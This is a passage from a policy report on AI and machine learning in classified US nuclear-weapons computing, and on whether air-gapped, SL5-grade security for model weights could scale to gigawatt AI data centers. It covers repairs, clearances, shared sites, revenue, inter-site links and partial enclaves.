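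| Chandler, three laboratories | 2025–2026 | 64 in the largest related run | Apparently unclassified | Continued pretraining |
| Secret/Restricted Data cloud | From June 2026 | Not published | Classified | Planned, no results yet |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Classified use from March 2028 | 144, plus an unpublished number | Classified | Training and inference planned |

### Surrogates

Researchers make a surrogate by running a slow physics calculation many times, training a small neural network on the inputs and results, and using the network in the simulation in place of the calculation. The network can be much faster, but it may be badly wrong for conditions outside its training runs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formed its Vidya project in 2019 to bring several such efforts together. The team adapts open-source machine learning packages to weapons design, including problems with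 little data.

Surrogate models are trained from scratch, and classified systems are a natural place to train them because the training data comes from simulations already there. This work offers little insight into frontier AI, since a surrogate can be millions of times smaller than a large language model.

### Livermore's language model services

Livermore's computing center has three network zones, two unclassified and one classified. Its LLamaMe service, which lets users' programs send questions to a language model, has been available in all three since April 2025, according to *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (Venezuela, 2025). In October 2025, the classified version ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on four H100 GPUs.

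Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has since added models to its classified zone and now lists six, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They run on four H100s and 24 older AMD GPUs. All six have openly published weights, so the laboratory could download them elsewhere and transfer them in, for example over the one-way links that carry files to its classified networks.

A companion tool searches a user's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the question. The model can then answer from classified reports without changing its weights. The software can run offline, and Venezuela lists Venado among the model services it can connect to.

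Livermore users can also use commercial frontier models, but only with unclassified data, including sensitive data that the government calls controlled unclassified information. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes a $500 annual allowance per user for these models. For weapons data, Livermore's own service offers only the open models.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado, at Los Alamos, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. Its capacity is therefore about 2,600 H100-equivalents, a little more than Sierra's and about 6% of El Capitan's. It began with unclassified science in 2024. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move it to a classified network, where all three weapons laboratories would share it.

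By late August, Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory named plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats among the planned uses. OpenAI said up to 15,000 scientists would have access, the Albuquerque Journal reported. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos reported in *Mission Platform* that use had increased.

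Venado, at Los Alamos, is the clearest case of a company's secret model weights running on an isolated government machine. OpenAI had to trust the laboratory with those weights, while the laboratory had to accept a model it had not built. The launch came about seven months after the agreement, a period that included moving the whole computer to another network. Los Alamos describes running o3 on Venado but does not mention training it there.

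### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. It was the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to apply AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers to research. Williams (2026), who heads the NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the laboratories used a licensed commercial frontier model on air-gapped classified computers, with safeguards configured for national security work. The model was almost certainly o3, running on Venado.

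Engineers connected the model to their simulation tools. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead for the project, gives the example of a structure that has to hold a payload in a certain place without overheating. The AI ran simulations of possible designs, compared the results and presented the engineer with several options. El Capitan's reported role was to simulate heat flow and vibration, which is the kind of physics work it usually does.

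According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, AI tools helped design the test vehicles' internal structure and decide where to put sensors and power connections. The teams designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026. In May they dropped half-scale versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet in Utah, and NNSA (2026) called both flights successful.

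NNSA says the method was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Sandia compares five months with about two years, which is about five times faster. These figures don't isolate the contribution of AI, because the team also 3D-printed the 11-foot body in under six days. Sandia describes the vehicle as a concept demonstrator that it does not intend to produce. Still, the project shows that a frontier model can operate engineering software on a classified network and help build a vehicle that flies.

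The engineers told SIGNAL Media that one of the harder problems was sharing design files among so many sites.

### The Secret/Restricted Data cloud

On June 30, the NNSA announced a new cloud service in collaboration with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business (NNSA, 2026). It is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to hold and process Restricted Data, the US legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons. The service is meant to give laboratories and factories common tools for design, simulation and data analysis, and to host the NNSA's first Genesis Mission workloads.

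The announcement does not include the chip count, power, location or name of any AI model. It also includes no results, so the cloud is better evidence that this use is permitted than that it works well. Amazon, which also owns and operates the New Carlisle AI campus, one of the largest AI sites, now has some experience with isolated computing for weapons work.

### Training on the laboratories' own data

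Commercial models contain little information about nuclear weapons engineering because the relevant documents are not on the internet. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA's simulation program, said in December 2025 that the agency would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" on its classified data, which suggests that it did not yet have that capability.

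Hammond's comments come from *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, a Sandia Lab News article about a prototype called Chandler. The three weapons laboratories trained it by federated learning. As in DiLoCo, the sites train separate copies of a model and periodically combine the weights, but each copy learns only from its own site's data. The laboratories can thus share what a model has learned without exchanging documents, though they are still studying how to keep a model from memorizing documents and repeating them.

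*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes tests that continued the pretraining of open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 family, on about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers. For comparison, the team also trained the 70-billion-parameter model without federation, making two passes over the papers in 38 hours on 64 MI300As. This took 2,432 chip-hours, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. The federated version at that size was still in progress. The federated runs included RZAdams, a Livermore machine in an unclassified zone, so the other linked systems were probably unclassified too.

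The 70-billion-parameter test also gives a rare measurement of how well El Capitan's type of chip trains a language model. Each MI300A processed 638 tokens per second. At about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 638 ≈ 268 teraflop/s per chip

This is about 27% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is respectable but below the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assumed for large training runs. If all 44,544 chips in El Capitan sustained this rate, they would process 28 million tokens per second and could train a 70-billion-parameter model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in about 15 days.

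A real run would take longer. Carlson reports frequent timeouts on the MI300A and trouble saving and converting checkpoints, and a job on the full machine would lose more time to communication and failures. According to Gonsiorowski, Livermore provides versions of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, that are tuned for El Capitan. Sandia Lab News mentions good scaling results for the training software on El Capitan but doesn't give the number of chips.

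El Capitan could therefore probably pretrain a mid-sized language model behind an air gap. It is more likely that nobody has tried, because a long run would have taken much of the machine away from weapons designers only months after they received it, and Hammond's statement also suggests that no such run took place. The lack of a public record doesn't rule out a secret run by the NNSA.

### Mission

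Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building Mission, a classified Los Alamos machine, to replace Crossroads, an older computer that runs on CPUs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes a machine with three partitions that uses Nvidia's Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs.

| Partition | Main chips | Intended work | Published count | Planned delivery |
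|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | Rubin GPUs, 72 per rack | Running frontier models; simulations that need very fast links | 144 GPUs | November 2026 |
| Sandstone | Rubin GPUs, 4 per node | AI training; moderate-size 3D simulations | Not published | September 2027 |
| Ranger | Vera CPUs | The most complex 3D simulations | 2,300 CPUs | September 2027 |

The Starlight count comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), which describes two racks. Together, the racks equal about 580 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA reports 2,300 standalone CPUs, presumably all in Ranger.

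Classified production should begin in March 2028. Under an earlier schedule, the laboratory would have accepted the whole machine in August or September 2027, about when the two largest partitions are now due to arrive.

Mission's final power draw and separate price are not public. Before Los Alamos chose a supplier, the plan allowed for 20 MW, according to TechRadar's *Nothing personal*. That is less than 2% of Colossus 2's IT power. HPE says that Mission and Vision, its unclassified sister machine, are part of a $370 million Department of Energy investment. At Epoch's rate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and network equipment, $370 million would buy about 14 MW for both machines combined.

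Los Alamos says Sandstone will support training for models with more than 500 billion parameters. That is a frontier-size model, but holding one in memory takes far fewer GPUs than pretraining it. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would take up 8 terabytes, which fits on about 29 Rubin GPUs with 280 GB each. Pretraining the model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 4,800 of these GPUs, if every token used all the parameters and the chips reached 40% of their 16-bit peak. Los Alamos has not published Sandstone's GPU count, so the statement could refer to either pretraining or fine-tuning.

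### What an AI chip means for weapons codes

Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for AI, and its FP64 vector speed is only about half that of El Capitan's MI300A. Many weapons calculations depend more on memory speed, however, and there Rubin is about four times as fast, at 22 terabytes per second. For a calculation like the HPCG benchmark, which reads 12 bytes for every two operations, the limit is:

22 terabytes per second ÷ 12 bytes × 2 operations ≈ 3.7 teraflop/s per chip

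Rubin's FP64 units can do about nine times that much, so they would not limit such a calculation. They would limit codes that do a lot of FP64 arithmetic on each number they fetch, unless programmers can use emulation.

Other weapons codes suit GPUs poorly because they branch often and jump around in memory. Los Alamos is giving these codes a CPU partition, and it expects each Ranger node to run them more than three times as fast as a Crossroads node, with little more than recompiling. Livermore needed years to prepare its codes for Sierra's GPUs, so avoiding a similar rewrite is a substantial benefit. However, the partition makes the machine more complicated, with three kinds of hardware to maintain.

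Los Alamos argues that it can rely on the AI industry to pay for most chip development and can spend its own money on changes that weapons codes need. This reliance makes the laboratory vulnerable to Nvidia's priorities, since a chip after Rubin could lose most of its FP64 speed, as the B300 did.

Mission will also use Nvidia's InfiniBand network, so its GPU partitions will resemble a small commercial AI cluster. Los Alamos's experience repairing and updating them in isolation should apply to AI companies more directly than Livermore's with El Capitan.

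### Genesis Mission funding

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It was a $320 million initiative when announced, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a White House official had put federal commitments at more than $5 billion and the department had announced the first 278 projects. Another $159 million in project awards followed in October, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

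Published sources link little of this money to classified computing. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Livermore leads another ten, in areas including materials and biology (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *AI at LLNL*). NNSA (2026) presents Mission as part of the Genesis effort, but the machine belongs to the older Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which has its own budget.

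Even if the government spent the whole $5 billion on one AI site, at Epoch's full rate of $38 million per megawatt it would pay for about 130 MW, roughly a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

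## Whether the precedent holds at gigawatt scale

An air gap should be technically possible at a gigawatt site. Repairs, staffing and construction get harder mostly in proportion to the site's size, so a company can meet them with more people and spare hardware. Commercial ownership causes more trouble, because companies share sites, hire researchers who can't easily get government clearances, and earn money from the same chips they use for training. Training one model across distant sites adds a problem that comes from the workload itself and has no agreed solution.

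### The standard an isolated site would have to meet

Most proposals use a scale from RAND, a US research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority operations. The recommended SL5 measures include a completely isolated network, regular inspection of devices and mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed. A former Israeli intelligence operative quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* called the standard "really hard" to achieve.

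The most detailed plan for SL5 so far comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that consulted security staff at several AI developers. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design has two layers:

- An outer network, with no connection to the outside world, holds the developer's research and experiments.
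- Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and run only software that staff have tested and signed.

Hardware at each enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave, so copying out a model would take impractically long. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with no wireless devices and shielding against stray radio signals.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published in July, the US standards agency NIST starts from supercomputer security and looks for gaps. It therefore treats machines like El Capitan as a useful but incomplete model. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held the same month lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a separate RAND standard for SL3.

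RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that developers could build today with proven technology. These sites would run only finished models, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software suits them much better than it suits training sites, where researchers constantly change the code.

### Repairs

In a cluster of 500,000 chips, something fails every few minutes. If a technician had to pass through a security checkpoint for each failure, the site might spend much of its time waiting for repairs.

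The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B in 2024. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Scaled in proportion to El Capitan's size, that gives:

419 ÷ 54 days ÷ 16,384 × 44,544 ≈ 21 interruptions a day

The same calculation gives 237 a day for 500,000 chips. Chips and software have changed since 2024, so this is a historical illustration, but newer figures are of the same order of magnitude.

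| Training system | Interruptions per 1,000 accelerators per day | Scaled to 44,544 | Scaled to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s (2024) | 0.47 | 21 | 237 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (2026) | 0.29 | 13 | 144 |
| 504 B200s over 55 days (2026) | 0.61 | 27 | 307 |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs (2026) | 0.80 | 36 | 400 |

The B200 row rests on only 17 failures, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher or much lower. Both newer Meta rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day at the smaller size. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would have one interruption every 50 minutes, but the paper gives one every 18 minutes. Either failures grow faster than the number of chips, or the two figures count different events.

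Many interruptions need no technician. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, with 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73%. About 60% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job involved a particular hardware component, and some of those needed new firmware rather than a new part.

Repairs can also wait. Meta keeps spare GPUs ready, and its software removes a faulty server and restarts the job without it. Restarting takes time with or without an air gap. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that at 100,000 GPUs, conventional methods would leave only 44% of the time for useful training. Their own method, which restarts only the affected copy of the model, raises this to 80%. An air gap would mainly keep broken servers out of service longer.

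*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to servers, a site with 500,000 chips in 62,500 servers would need roughly 40 to 100 repairs a day. If security checks added a week to each repair, about 290 to 720 more servers would be idle at any time, or 0.5 to 1.2% of the site. The owner could make up for that by buying about 1% more hardware.

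The number of technicians is also manageable. If each repair takes two people four hours, and each person works 230 days a year, the AI site needs about 65 to 165 cleared technicians. Under the same assumptions, El Capitan's 11,136 nodes would need 12 to 29. Newer rack systems put four GPUs in each replaceable unit instead of eight, which could double the number of technicians the AI site needs.

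Vendor repair is more awkward because outside engineers need clearances or escorts, and failed drives may still hold part of a model. A careful operator would destroy those drives instead of sending them back. Livermore has dealt with both problems on a smaller scale. A much larger site would need more escorts and spare parts, but the procedure would be the same.

### Staff and clearances

The technicians would make up only part of a site's staff. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts 600 permanent jobs for a planned AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky. The government already grants security clearances to far larger workforces at its weapons laboratories, so it could vet 600 people given enough time and money.

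Security clearances are harder to get for AI researchers than for data center technicians. The scientists who use El Capitan already hold clearances because they work on weapons. AI companies recruit internationally, but US clearances normally go only to citizens. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a large fraction of researchers at the leading US developers are Chinese nationals. A company that adopted the government's system could lose some of the people it most needs, even if its data center employed few technicians.

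Thiergart and colleagues propose a private alternative with five levels of access. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and the company would rescreen people with the most access every 13 months. The two highest levels would add interviews with the person and their references. A company can't search intelligence files or compel answers as the government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5.

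The draft rules would also affect daily work. Only people with the highest level of access could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Every terminal on the isolated network would be inside such an area, so a researcher without that access would need an escort to use one. A company with hundreds of researchers would probably have to give nearly all of them the highest level of access or relax the rule.

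An air gap does little to stop people from sharing what they remember. RAND has extended its five security levels from weights to "algorithmic insights," the ideas that make training work better, and counts 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. A model's weights take up terabytes, but an employee can explain a useful training trick in a conversation. Weapons scientists who disclose secrets face prison under laws written for nuclear information. AI companies mostly rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, which work less well against someone who moves abroad.

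### Construction

Livermore put El Capitan in an existing secure building, and more than five years passed between the contract and acceptance. Frontier AI sites go up much faster. According to Epoch AI, land clearing for Colossus 2 began in late February 2025, and the site had 946 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026, less than sixteen months later.

Fast construction brings in many workers. The Department of Energy expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah, more than thirteen times the permanent staff. Most of the workers would leave before the site held any secrets, but they could hide devices in the building. In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, and it eventually replaced the upper floors. Inspecting one computer hall for such devices is feasible, but inspecting a campus of many buildings,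 with its power and cooling equipment, takes far more work and may miss more.

Expansion makes this worse because builders and operators are on the site at the same time. In June 2026, the roof of Colossus 2's third building was half finished while the first two buildings were running. An owner could fence off each new building and connect it to the isolated network only after inspection. That should work, but it would delay every expansion.

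Existing sites are even harder to secure. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the start. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for a new data center because, it says, owners can't add this level of security later. It also points out that replacing failed parts constantly requires new components, many of which come from China.

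El Capitan moved from unclassified to classified work within months, but its building was designed for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to make a similar switch. They aim for sites that could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Developers would have to prepare the buildings and order suitable chips years in advance, even if they never made the switch.

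### Shared sites

A single agency, the NNSA, decides who may use El Capitan and under what rules. At many AI sites, one company owns the chips and others use them. Epoch AI lists these owners and users:

| Site | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
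| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |

At Colossus 2, Anthropic runs its models on chips owned by a direct competitor, SpaceXAI (the AI business of SpaceX). To isolate the site, the two companies would have to agree on whose staff could enter, who would pay and who would approve outgoing data. Isolating the whole site also wouldn't protect the companies inside from one another, and Anthropic would be trusting a rival's technicians with physical access to its models.

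A shared site can still be isolated. Three weapons laboratories share El Capitan, but they all answer to the NNSA, follow the same clearance rules and have no commercial secrets to keep from one another. Rival companies could divide a site by building, with a separate isolated network in each. New Carlisle and Abilene each have a single user, so only the owner and that user would have to agree.

Hardware could reduce the need to trust a machine's owner. Confidential computing encrypts a program's data so that the owner can't read it while the program runs. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, however, this protection depends partly on the server's CPU, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and chip vendors don't design it to resist physical attack. A technician working for the owner might still read the data with the right equipment. Stronger protection requires changes to the chips, which take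 years.

This obstacle comes almost entirely from commercial ownership, so it would arise in a small data center with three rival tenants but not at a gigawatt site with one owner, one user and one set of rules.

### Lost revenue

AI companies can also use their training chips to serve customers, but not if those chips are isolated. Livermore gives up no sales by isolating El Capitan, so its experience doesn't show how much revenue an AI company could lose.

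At Epoch's rate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and network, the hardware for a gigawatt site costs $26 billion. Over an assumed life of five years, that is $5.2 billion a year, or about $14 million a day. If isolation wasted 5% of the site's time, the annual loss would be $260 million before counting lost sales. *Special Compute Zones*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that AI data centers must run around the clock because their hardware costs far more than their electricity.

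Opening a site late could cost even more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, or over $400 million for each month that construction checks and approvals added.

A company with connected clusters can also move chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. It could not do this freely across an air gap, because it would have to erase and inspect isolated machines before reconnecting them. Livermore's rules largely forbid reconnecting them. A developer would therefore have to decide long in advance how much capacity to isolate.

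Thiergart and colleagues reply that the most valuable use of frontier models is shifting from serving customers to the developer's own research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If a developer earned more from using its models to improve the next one than from selling access, it would lose fewer sales by isolating them, and theft would do it more damage. This is a forecast about company finances, though, and developers still need income from customers to pay for new sites.

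Competition makes the cost harder to accept. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, argues that a company bears only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model but pays the whole cost of preventing it. If only one company isolates its training, it may fall behind its rivals. A common rule or government funding would reduce that disadvantage. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed more than 20 experts and industry leaders. The resulting priorities included public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. Participants rated a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage highest, and an isolated data center was not among their top ten projects.

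### Links between buildings and sites

Large AI sites need protected cables even on a single campus. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings. In Meta's design, the buildings exchange gradients over cables that an isolated campus can keep inside its fence. Thiergart and colleagues would also put these cables in hardened conduits with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted.

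Training across distant campuses means sending data over cables that nobody can guard for their whole length. Encryption is the usual protection, and the NNSA already connects its sites through the Enterprise Secure Network. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

Even perfect encryption protects only the data crossing the cable between sites. An attacker who breaks into one site is inside the shared network, so each new site adds staff, buildings and equipment to defend.

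The greater difficulty is that exchanging gradients defeats the limit on outgoing data. The limit works only if outgoing data is much smaller than the weights, but a gradient is as large as the weights. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, the two sites needed a link of 200 GB per second. At that speed, a thief who controlled one end could copy all 2 TB of 16-bit weights in 10 seconds.

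Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep each weight enclave at one facility, forbid direct network links between enclaves, and require encrypted drives for larger transfers. They acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible and list the security of long links as an open question. One speculative option is to carry gradients between sites once a day during reinforcement learning.

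Carrying the data between sites would be easy, since 2 TB fits on one drive. Keeping the copies of the model working together would be difficult, because at 10 seconds per step, each site would take 8,640 steps between daily exchanges, about 17 times as many as the 500 in the DiLoCo example. Nobody has shown publicly that frontier pretraining works with such long gaps.

El Capitan is not a precedent for training across distant sites, because a weapons simulation runs on one machine in one building. Classified networks show that encrypted links can join distant sites, but not at the speeds synchronized training needs. A developer can avoid needing such links by training on a single campus, if one campus has enough power.

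### Cost, delay and federal land

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars. An ordinary gigawatt site already costs about $38 billion at Epoch's rate, so Nevo's estimate doesn't show how much of the cost comes from security. Published proposals give no reliable estimate of that extra cost.

Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the facilities, and public-private partnerships would run them much as contractors run the national laboratories. That would remove several of the commercial obstacles, because one owner would set the rules and not depend on selling access. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't pretrain new ones. The preparatory work would take two to three years, and full-scale construction would follow the pilots.

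The government is already opening its land to AI data centers, though mostly for other reasons. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four sites for private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and the Savannah River Site. It said the program would lower energy costs and help power the global AI race.

Progress since then has been uneven:

- **Paducah.** The department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion campus, with its own gas and battery power plant, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026).
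- **Savannah River.** The NNSA itself chose Amentum, a government contractor, to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 GW of on-site power generation, as World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported in July.
- **Oak Ridge.** The department is not accepting the proposals it asked for and has turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

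The $100 billion for Paducah would pay for about 2.6 GW of IT power at Epoch's rate, or somewhat less because the sum also covers a power plant. These projects are similar in size to the largest AI sites. They do not yet resemble El Capitan in ownership or purpose, because private companies would develop them and their announced aims are energy, investment and competition with China. A site on federal land could still connect to the internet like any other.

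Savannah River is the most relevant of them. The NNSA has long guarded the site and cleared people to work there, and a lease could include security conditions. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) also ranks two NNSA weapons plants, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus, among the most promising sites for supplying power to AI. The ranking concerns electricity, not how easy it would be to isolate a data center there.

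### Isolating part of a site

A developer could isolate one building or hall and leave the rest of the site connected. An enclave with El Capitan's capacity, about 3% of Colossus 2's, would need only about 17,600 B300s and 37 MW, and would cost about $1.4 billion at Epoch's full rate. At the failure rates above, it would have 5 to 14 interruptions a day, so a few technicians could maintain it.

Such an enclave could train a large model. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed for 90 days:

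44,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.35 × 10^26 operations

That is more than three times the computation used to train Llama 3 405B. It would be enough to train a model that uses 630 billion parameters per token on all 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's corpus. Training in FP8 could nearly double the amount of computation. Meta trained a model with 2 trillion total parameters on about 32,000 GPUs, which is similar to the number of chips in El Capitan.

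The enclave would still be too small to match the largest training runs. If those runs need about a tenth of Colossus 2, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, a 90-day run would take about ten months in the enclave. An enclave big enough to finish in 90 days would need about 127 MW and cost $4.8 billion. It would still be far easier to guard than a whole gigawatt campus.

Partial isolation also eases the commercial obstacles. The rest of the site could keep serving customers, and other tenants could stay outside the enclave. The developer would lose flexibility over a tenth of its chips instead of all of them.

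The main weakness is that a thief could still reach the experiments that lead up to a large run. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put those experiments on an isolated network too, outside the weight enclaves. That network would need much more computing power than the final run alone.

A smaller enclave could instead handle only the later stages of training, or hold a model that proved dangerous or valuable after training. Nevo suggests the second use for pilot sites. In both cases, the model would first have been trained on connected machines, where someone might already have copied it.

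The enclave would also have to grow. If the largest runs grow as fast as the largest sites, whose capacity doubles every seven months, a run that needs 150,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 490,000 a year from now. The owner would have to bring new buildings, chips and workers inside the protected area almost continuously. Livermore's Sierra and El Capitan entered service about six years apart, so the lab's experience offers little guidance on expanding an isolated system at that rate.
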